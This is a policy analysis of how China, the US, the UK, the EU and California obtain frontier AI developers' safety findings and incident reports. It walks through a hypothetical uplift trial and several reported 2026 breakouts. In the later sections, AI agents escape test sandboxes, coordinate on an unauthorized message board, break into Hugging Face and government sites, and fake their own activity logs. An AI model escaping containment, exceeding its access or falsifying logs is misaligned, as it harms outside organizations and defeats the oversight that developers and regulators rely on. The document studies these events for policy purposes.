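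The developer first assesses the service, or hires an outside firm to do so. It sends the assessment to the provincial cyberspace office with its service agreement, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office can try out the model before passing the file to the CAC, which publishes the names of services that complete the process. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed it. A company that builds a product on a listed model generally has a simpler registration.

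A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, specified what the assessment should cover, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as unfair competition, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical advice. Its main test uses a bank of at least 2,000 questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Another test uses a separate bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent.

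The 31 risks include neither loss of control nor weapons uplift. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with biological or chemical weapons, but it included no tests for these dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee first published in 2024, discusses loss of control and weapons uplift in more detail, but it is voluntary.

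China's refusal test could still include a question about making a nerve agent, since the list covers terrorism and violence. But a refusal test measures the safeguards of a finished product, whereas an uplift trial can measure the model without them. A chatbot can therefore pass the refusal test perfectly even if its underlying model is dangerous.

The Interim Measures don't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without an assessment.

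Once a service is running, Article 14 requires the provider to tell the authorities when it discovers illegal content or a user who is using the service for illegal activity. The rule sets no deadline in hours, but it would cover a user who is about to release a nerve agent, a case that SB 53 might not cover. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors when asked.

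The CAC's lists name the services that completed the filing, but they don't include the assessments or the reasons other services failed. Outsiders can't tell whether officials informally ask about dangerous capabilities, or whether a developer has ever volunteered results on them.

### China's cybersecurity incident rules

China also has very short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. The CAC's reporting rules took effect on 1 November 2025 and cover anyone who builds or operates a network in China or provides services through one, so they apply to AI developers even though they don't mention AI. The reporting period starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident, according to China Law Library's translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

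| Network affected | First report goes to | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical information infrastructure | Cybersecurity agency and police | 1 hour |
| Central government bodies and affiliated institutions | Their own cyberspace affairs office | 2 hours |
| Any other network | Provincial cyberspace agency | 4 hours |

Most AI developers would presumably have four hours to report a reportable breach after learning of it. The report should include a preliminary analysis of the cause, the expected course of events and leads on the attacker. If the company can't work these out in time, it can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. It has 30 days after resolving the incident to submit a full analysis, including who was responsible.

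Penalties increase if a late, incomplete or false report causes significant harm. A company that responds properly and reports on time may get a reduced penalty or none, which gives it a reason to report its own mistakes. It isn't publicly known how consistently the authorities apply either rule to AI developers.

In China, an event counts as an incident only if it harms networks, information systems or data and negatively affects the country, society or the economy, according to DLA Piper's *China* (2025). Companies must grade each incident and report only those in the top three of four grades. Under a grading guide that appears to date from a 2023 draft, an incident gets the top grade if it causes over 100 million yuan (about $14 million) in direct losses, leaks the personal information of more than 100 million people, or involves the theft of important data that poses an especially serious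 threat to national security.

The theft of a frontier model's weights could qualify on the last ground even if nobody was injured, which is not the case in California. But if a model deceived its developer without harming any network or data, that would not count as a cybersecurity incident in China. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers, the company running those servers would have the clearest duty to report it, but might not know whose agent was responsible.

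Another Chinese regulation may apply before an incident occurs. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* contrasts the incident rules with the Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025. Those regulations require companies to report security defects and vulnerabilities in their network products and services, within 24 hours if they endanger national security or the public interest. A reliable method of defeating a chatbot's safeguards might count as a vulnerability. Calling the model's knowledge of virology a defect would be a stretch, and there is no well-known case of the authorities doing so.

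### Findings before release

China reliably receives a developer's findings before public release, but they are about content. South Korea asks about more dangerous risks, but its draft timetable starts from confirmation rather than release, so the first results could arrive weeks after the model goes on sale. The EU's code of practice comes closer to combining early reporting with coverage of those risks, since signatories send a report on a model's systemic risks by the time it goes on the market.

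The hypothetical uplift trial ended on 10 April. If South Korea treated the model as covered and kept the one-month rule for new risks, the ministry would get the result by 10 May, before California on 1 July or New York on 30 July. However, the developer in the example keeps its model for internal use, and the Korean Act defines AI developers as companies that develop AI and *provide* it. The company could argue that it has no obligations to the ministry until it offers the model to someone.

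A Chinese developer with the same result would not have to file an assessment while it kept the model internal. If it then launched a chatbot in May, it could give the CAC an assessment showing that the chatbot refused every test question about pathogens, and it would not have to mention the uplift trial.

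## United States federal law and voluntary testing agreements

The United States government would have no better claim to the uplift result than China's regulator. No federal statute in force at the start of December 2026 requires a frontier developer to report safety findings as such. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has introduced a bill to change this. His announcement, printed in the Gladewater Mirror as *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, states that the country has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". As the bill's sponsor, Moran has a reason to stress the gap, but the Trump administration relies on companies to volunteer access to their models, which it would hardly need to do if a statute already guaranteed it the results.

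Federal law has general versions of two of the four reporting devices, the duty to answer and the ban on false statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer written questions, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that offer companion chatbots, and congressional committees can subpoena documents. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a federal crime.

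The closest thing to an event-reporting requirement is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. A frontier developer might count as an operator, but it would report only attacks on its own systems, not dangerous test results or, apparently, attacks by its model on someone else.

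### The reporting rule of 2023

For almost 15 months, the federal government required companies to report test results. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defense. Companies that were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to report to the Commerce Department. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

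The reports had to cover the training itself, the protection of the model's weights and the results of adversarial tests. The order therefore required more information than California requires in its summaries, and developers had to start reporting before a model was finished. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

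President Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) recounts. He didn't need Congress's approval, because it had never voted on the reporting rule. The government kept the reports confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much officials learned from them.

### Agreements with the US testing center

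Biden's order also led to the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that has survived under new names. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". His examples did not include loss of control. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

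On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to match the new administration's priorities. It concludes that every major American frontier lab now takes part, though these five do not include Meta.

#### What the testers get

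Under the agreements, government staff can evaluate models before release and study them afterwards. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so testers can find dangerous information that the safeguards would block in the public version.

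The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a task force of national security specialists, so people who know how real weapons programs work can judge whether a model's advice would help one. No state office that receives summaries under SB 53 or the RAISE Act has comparable access.

But a developer can give the center access to a model without sharing its own findings about it. If the company with the uplift trial gave the center its model on 11 April, the testers could ask the model about virology and might well become alarmed, but they would not automatically learn that untrained people had already succeeded with its help. The center describes "information-sharing" as one purpose of the agreements, but its announcement doesn't list any internal results that a company must hand over.

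#### Publication and withdrawal

The announcement sets no rule about who may publish the results. It mentions product improvements and a better understanding within government, but no public reports. The center published some evaluations until this year. One from September 2025 found that DeepSeek's models were worse than American ones on performance and security. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so the center didn't need an agreement to test them.

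It has since stopped publishing, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The public therefore can't tell whether the more recent evaluations found serious problems or whether companies fixed them.

The announcement also includes no penalty for leaving an agreement or holding back a model. No statute requires participation, so a company that withdrew would not break federal law, but it might still face political consequences. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its restrictions on autonomous weapons. That dispute wasn't about testing, and a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", but other developers will have noticed how much trouble the government can cause a company without a reporting law.

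#### The center's independence

Officials pushed out the center's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the White House was worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The center receives $10 million a year. It has no permanent basis in statute, so a future administration could easily close it, just as the current one was able to rename it.

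In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that center staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

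Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring the center more attention and possibly more money. Both could happen. A tester who briefs the president's staff directly can get a fast response to an alarming result, but the staff can also decide to withhold it from everyone else. Regular publication would make suppression easier to notice.

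### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its own testing body in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute also depends on voluntary access, and has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before their release. The government signed memoranda of understanding with all three companies in 2025, but these record an intention to cooperate and give the institute no legal right of access to models. A company that withheld a model would face no statutory penalty in Britain either.

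According to the Associated Press, the institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart. It also publishes more.

In April 2026, for example, the institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. None of the models the institute had tested before had completed the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company. The evaluation did give people who couldn't use the model independent evidence about it, which no reporting law in this period required anyone to provide.

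### The June 2026 framework

Mythos Preview's hacking ability helped persuade the Trump administration to take more interest in unreleased models. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on 2 June and which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It works roughly like this:

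1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities and a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access so they can strengthen their defenses.

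The government can get a model up to 30 days before its release to partners, not its public launch. If partners were due to get a model on 1 June, the government could have it from 2 May. The framework sets no time for the government to see a model that the company plans to keep for internal use, because that model has no partner release date.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The model in the uplift trial could be very dangerous in a laboratory but mediocre at hacking, and so might never become a covered frontier model.

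Section 3(c) of the order prevents agencies from reading the framework as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but it doesn't mention mandatory reporting. An agency could still try to use another law to require reports, though the administration has shown no sign of wanting that.

#### A framework the public cannot read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others the next day. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models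 remains hidden* (2026).

Keeping benchmarks secret is easy to defend, because a developer could use a public benchmark to train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could use it to learn which skills are worth pursuing. But these reasons don't explain why the rules for companies must be secret too.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes third-party assessments by federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't rely on AI developers for funding. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would take longer, but it seems a sensible way to catch errors without declassifying the benchmark. The federation also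 wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since a company that is refused early access currently can't tell why.

Voluntary arrangements can affect how companies release models. OpenAI, for example, limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But the order gives the government no power to compel a company that refuses such a request.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, did not sign.

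Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which describes four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, including whether it hacks other systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
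- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

A serious finding should therefore reach the company's directors, but none of the four layers sends it to the government. Illinois, by comparison, will at least receive a redacted copy of the audit report.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment for national security risks argues that the accord has no legal force. The accord's central sentence states what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do, and government lawyers would strike those words from an agreement they hoped to enforce. The committee must make sure that its own agreements are effective, verifiable and enforceable, and the accord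 falls well short of that test. The accord ends a little more firmly, stating that the companies "are committed" to the controls, but it sets no consequence for breaking that commitment.

The accord might have some indirect legal force. If a signatory announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. California could argue that it was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Either case would depend on the company's public statements, so a company that quietly dropped its audits would be much harder to pursue.

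#### First deadlines

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is among its other leaders, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make it due around 1 February 2027.

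Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering systems unexpectedly. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance.

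These dates make the accord easier to check, because journalists can ask each company on 1 January for the name of its auditor. But they can't easily find out what the auditor saw, and neither can the government unless the company chooses to tell it.

### Arguments over voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to the early, in-depth access it gives officials. More than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models without their usual safeguards, provide better evidence than a short summary filed three months later. Testers can change their methods as models improve, whereas a legislature may take years to revise a definition. A company may also be franker about an ambiguous result if it doesn't expect a lawyer to use it against the company. This advantage is plausible but hard to verify, because results under the agreements are mostly private.

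The main objection to voluntary testing agreements is that a company can stop cooperating. It can also cooperate selectively, by offering only the models it expects to do well or allowing too little time for difficult tests. Developers have the same freedom with private evaluators. Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives have promoted outside evaluation of their companies, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them.

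Voluntary access also depends on the government remaining interested. In 2026 the companies kept their agreements, while the American center lost two directors and stopped publishing. A company could truthfully say it had met every government request, even if there had been very few.

Much of this is a reason to combine legal requirements with voluntary agreements. A statute could require a developer to tell the government promptly about a dangerous result and leave the details of follow-up testing to an agreement. The developer would then have less control over whether officials learn of a danger, and testers would keep the flexibility that makes the current agreements useful.

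### Federal bills and state laws

Any such statute would have to deal with preemption, the rule that federal law can override state law. The AI industry has sought a single national standard for some time. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later attempt through the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

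Trump then tried to limit the state laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, linked some broadband funding to that list, and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

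The order singles out laws that make developers "disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. This could be grounds for challenging SB 53 and laws modeled on it. The argument looks stronger against a duty to publish an opinion about risk than against a duty to file a confidential accident report, since companies in many industries already file such reports.

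An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the California, New York and Illinois laws still stand. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. For three years, it would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In return, large developers would have faced audits every six months by licensed auditors with full access to records, staff and systems. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have established the testing center in law and given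 it $300 million over three years, ten times its present funding.

According to Tech Times, it would have required developers to report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they were urgent. California's deadlines are the same. If it had replaced the state laws, developers that also operate in New York or Illinois would have had more time to report incidents but would have faced much more frequent audits.

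The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. It requires risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

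The November elections changed the negotiations by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers. Trahan has been reworking the bill, possibly without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the new version would expand incident reporting, require disclosures about recursive self-improvement, and preempt only state laws that are less strict than the federal bill. A company could then no longer use federal law to escape a stricter state deadline, which would remove much of what the industry wanted from a federal bill.

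Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill in March that would preempt state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The draft's audits look for discrimination based on political views, so they would do little to uncover a dangerous capability.

Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. Incoming Democratic leaders have promised investigations, and Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the likely subjects. For much of 2027, a subpoena may be the federal government's strongest tool for obtaining a safety finding.

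#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's bill is narrower than the FRONTIER Act and would do more about dangerous test results. The Commerce Department would designate models that pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have seven days to report any of several discoveries:

- a model's attempt to evade human oversight or resist being shut down;
- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
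- an ability that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself;
- other risks, including those from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Incidents would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. These would include the theft of a model's weights and an agent's attempt to avoid shutdown, even if the company stopped them in time. The company could file what it knew and add details later. For the most serious findings, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours.

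Under this bill, the developer whose uplift trial ended on 10 April would probably have to report the result by 17 April, well before its summary reached California or New York, but only if the department had already designated the model. Officials can't easily designate a model they have never heard of, so the bill would work much better for internal models if developers had to apply the department's thresholds themselves and report any model that crossed them.

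## The Hugging Face breach as a test of the duties

No federal reporting law was in force in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Governments and the public learned about the breach mainly from Hugging Face, from OpenAI's voluntary statements and, in the autumn, from a state investigation. The California office that receives incident reports said SB 53 didn't require a report on the breach.

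### From the first signs to the August reports

OpenAI had some warning. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity by its agents in May, about two months before the breach. The agents gained unauthorized internet access during an internal test in June and July.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside the company's systems for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, but the public didn't learn whose agent it was until five days later.

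OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives 20 July as the date of discovery, when the company concluded that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the company told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is unclear which authorities these were or when they learned of the incident.

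In its later lawsuit, California says OpenAI claims it realized it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, the clock for any reporting deadline that ran from OpenAI's discovery would have started about a week after the attack ended.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a longer account, alongside an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, which matters a good deal under California's law.

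The investigation was independent, but OpenAI set its boundaries. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well the company had investigated, or whether it had acted properly on what it knew. The public record is therefore weakest on when OpenAI knew enough to tell someone, and most reporting deadlines run from that point. Members of Congress have demanded key records from the company, with little success.

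### Why California's office said no report was due

The California Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the breach on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services (OES), told the committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that lawmakers hadn't intended the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

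In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank. They tested the breach against the four kinds of critical safety incident. They ruled out interference with weights and loss of control because nobody was hurt, although "loss of control" sounds like a description of the breach. They also ruled out catastrophic harm because the known losses were far too small. That left deception of the developer, the only category that requires no harm.

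This category has three conditions, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met all of them.

The first is the deception. In July, the agents might simply have been using every available means to finish their task, and nobody said publicly whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, it hadn't designed the test to find out whether the models would attack a real company, so they thought the breach arguably met this condition. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but this reads too much into the exception.

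The last condition, that the incident demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, seemed to them the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases risk a little, and a breach with limited losses and no injuries is far less severe than an event with mass casualties.

#### The faked logs

Snow spoke 16 days before the August reports came out. An agent that fakes its activity log is deceiving whoever reads the log, so the first condition now looks much easier to satisfy. The case for the third condition is also stronger than it was in July. Hundreds of agents coordinated a cyberattack without their developer noticing, which is one of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists. A company could still argue that breaking into Hugging Face is very different from causing $1 billion in damage. But the question is closer than Snow suggested, and the spokesperson's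 later statement doesn't address the logs.

If the faked logs made the breach reportable, OpenAI's 15 days would have run from when it discovered them. It knew of them by 26 August at the latest, so its report would have been due by 10 September. An incident can become reportable weeks after it becomes public, if an investigation uncovers concealed activity by the model. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI sent OES a report after finding the logs.

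Arnold and Llerena raise the related objection that SB 53's definition requires a developer to determine both whether a model deceived it and whether the risk has increased before it has to report anything. Officials need detailed information to judge either question, and incident reports exist to provide that information.

California might not have learned much from a mandatory report anyway. OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July included most of the information required on the state's short form. The form covers none of the things Arnold and Llerena say officials would have wanted to know, such as how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it alerted those affected.

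At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that no frontier company had met the thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. OpenAI probably can't use the thresholds as a defense, because in May it had designated a document as its SB 53 framework, which it would hardly need if the law didn't apply to it.

### What OpenAI told the EU

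OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office. It had better reason to think it had to report there than in California. It has signed the code of practice, which sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, also belonged to a family that OpenAI had launched publicly on 9 July, so OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that the AI Act didn't yet apply to that model, whether or not it applied to the unreleased one.

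If OpenAI first reasonably suspected its models on 20 July, the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches ended on 25 July. If the breach counted only as harm to property or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, the company had until 4 August. As with the DseWiki report, the filing date isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met either deadline.

The legal duty is also uncertain, because it applies under the Act only if one of the harms listed in Article 3(49) occurred. The agents used stolen credentials and opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested links to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face reported no effect on other customers' models or data. The intrusion may count as harm to property or a breach of data protection rules, but a fairly mild case of either.

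The other reporting laws seem to have added little. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and they use California's four categories anyway. South Korea's ministry had said in January that no model met its criteria.

Data breach laws didn't fill the gap either. As KQED points out, California requires hacked companies to disclose a data breach, but no comparable rule required the company whose agents did the hacking to disclose it publicly. The victim often knows least about the cause. Hugging Face could describe what an agent had done on its servers, but only OpenAI could explain why the agent was there and whether it might happen again.

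### Delays in other cases

AI companies often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. In the table, "by" marks the latest possible date, so the developer or the public may have known sooner.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Developer knew | Public knew | Duty to report? |
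| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Arguable in the EU; not in California, according to OES |
| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | 11 May–2 July | Reportedly weeks before 5 September | 5 September | Doubtful in the EU, though OpenAI filed a report; not in California |
| OpenAI agents at RubyGems | May | By about 10 September | About 10 September | Disputed in the EU; apparently not in California |
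| OpenAI agents on Australian government websites | June | By 16 November | By 16 November | Probably not |
| Anthropic models at three organizations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Unclear in the EU; not in California |
| OpenAI agent in a training run | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | Apparently not |

The Australian case may be the most sensitive. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California alleges OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on the sites. It also alleges unauthorized access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, which is probably the same incident. Australian privacy law generally requires the body holding the data to report a serious breach. An agency can't do that if it hasn't noticed the breach and the developer hasn't told it. California's law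 wouldn't help, because access to health records causes no physical injury. The EU's definition protects fundamental rights under EU law, which Australian patients' records would not normally involve.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the public heard about them. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, and the publicity may have led Anthropic to review its old tests or to publish something it already knew.

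In late July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. It warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Chinese developers didn't mean nothing had happened. By early September, Meta had also disclosed that one of its systems had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover Meta's case or Anthropic's.

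OpenAI disclosed the September training-run incident much faster. According to IBTimes UK's summary of California's complaint, an agent escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Press Trust of India reported that the company had published an account by 25 September, though no law seems to have required it to. A developer can evidently disclose an incident within days if it notices promptly and wants to.

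The delay before a company notices an incident is harder to fix with a reporting deadline, because even the reasonable-belief standard depends on facts the company already has. A developer that monitors its agents poorly therefore gets more time than one that watches them closely, and may never have to report an incident that better monitoring would have caught. A shorter deadline won't help unless the law also requires developers to look for incidents.

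### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents of this kind. The company promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to CNA. A company spokesman described the framework as a way to identify when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed six reports of such behavior (CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

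The standard in OpenAI's framework is broader than any of the statutory ones. Uncertainty about an incident's significance is a reason to disclose it, whereas under SB 53 a company that is unsure whether an incident increased catastrophic risk has a reason not to report it. An agent that escapes its test environment and harms nobody could qualify for disclosure under the framework, and this is roughly the kind of near miss that the reporting laws leave out.

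But OpenAI decides what qualifies, and it can change the framework at any time. No regulator checks its list of incidents against its logs. As with the White House accord, if OpenAI advertised a policy and systematically ignored it, California might treat the policy as a misleading statement. But the Attorney General would first have to find out about the incidents OpenAI had left out.

### California's lawsuit

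California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the breach by early September. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. CNA describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The suit's allegations are unproven.

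The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public it kept such tests under strict control, and that the company didn't follow its own internal policies.

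#### The legal bases

The state's first claim relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California says that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents access other organizations' systems without permission.

The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the danger to everyone who relies on connected computers outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

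The suit is not brought under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and its introduction doesn't mention SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law lets it base a claim on a violation of another statute.

A claim under SB 53 that OpenAI failed to report the breach would have been awkward, since another state office had told legislators that no report was due. But two of the main accusations closely resemble violations of the law's ban on misleading statements and its duty to follow a published framework. Bonta may have avoided SB 53 because he would have had to connect each statement to catastrophic risk and overcome the good-faith exception. He would also have had to enforce a framework full of phrases such as "where appropriate".

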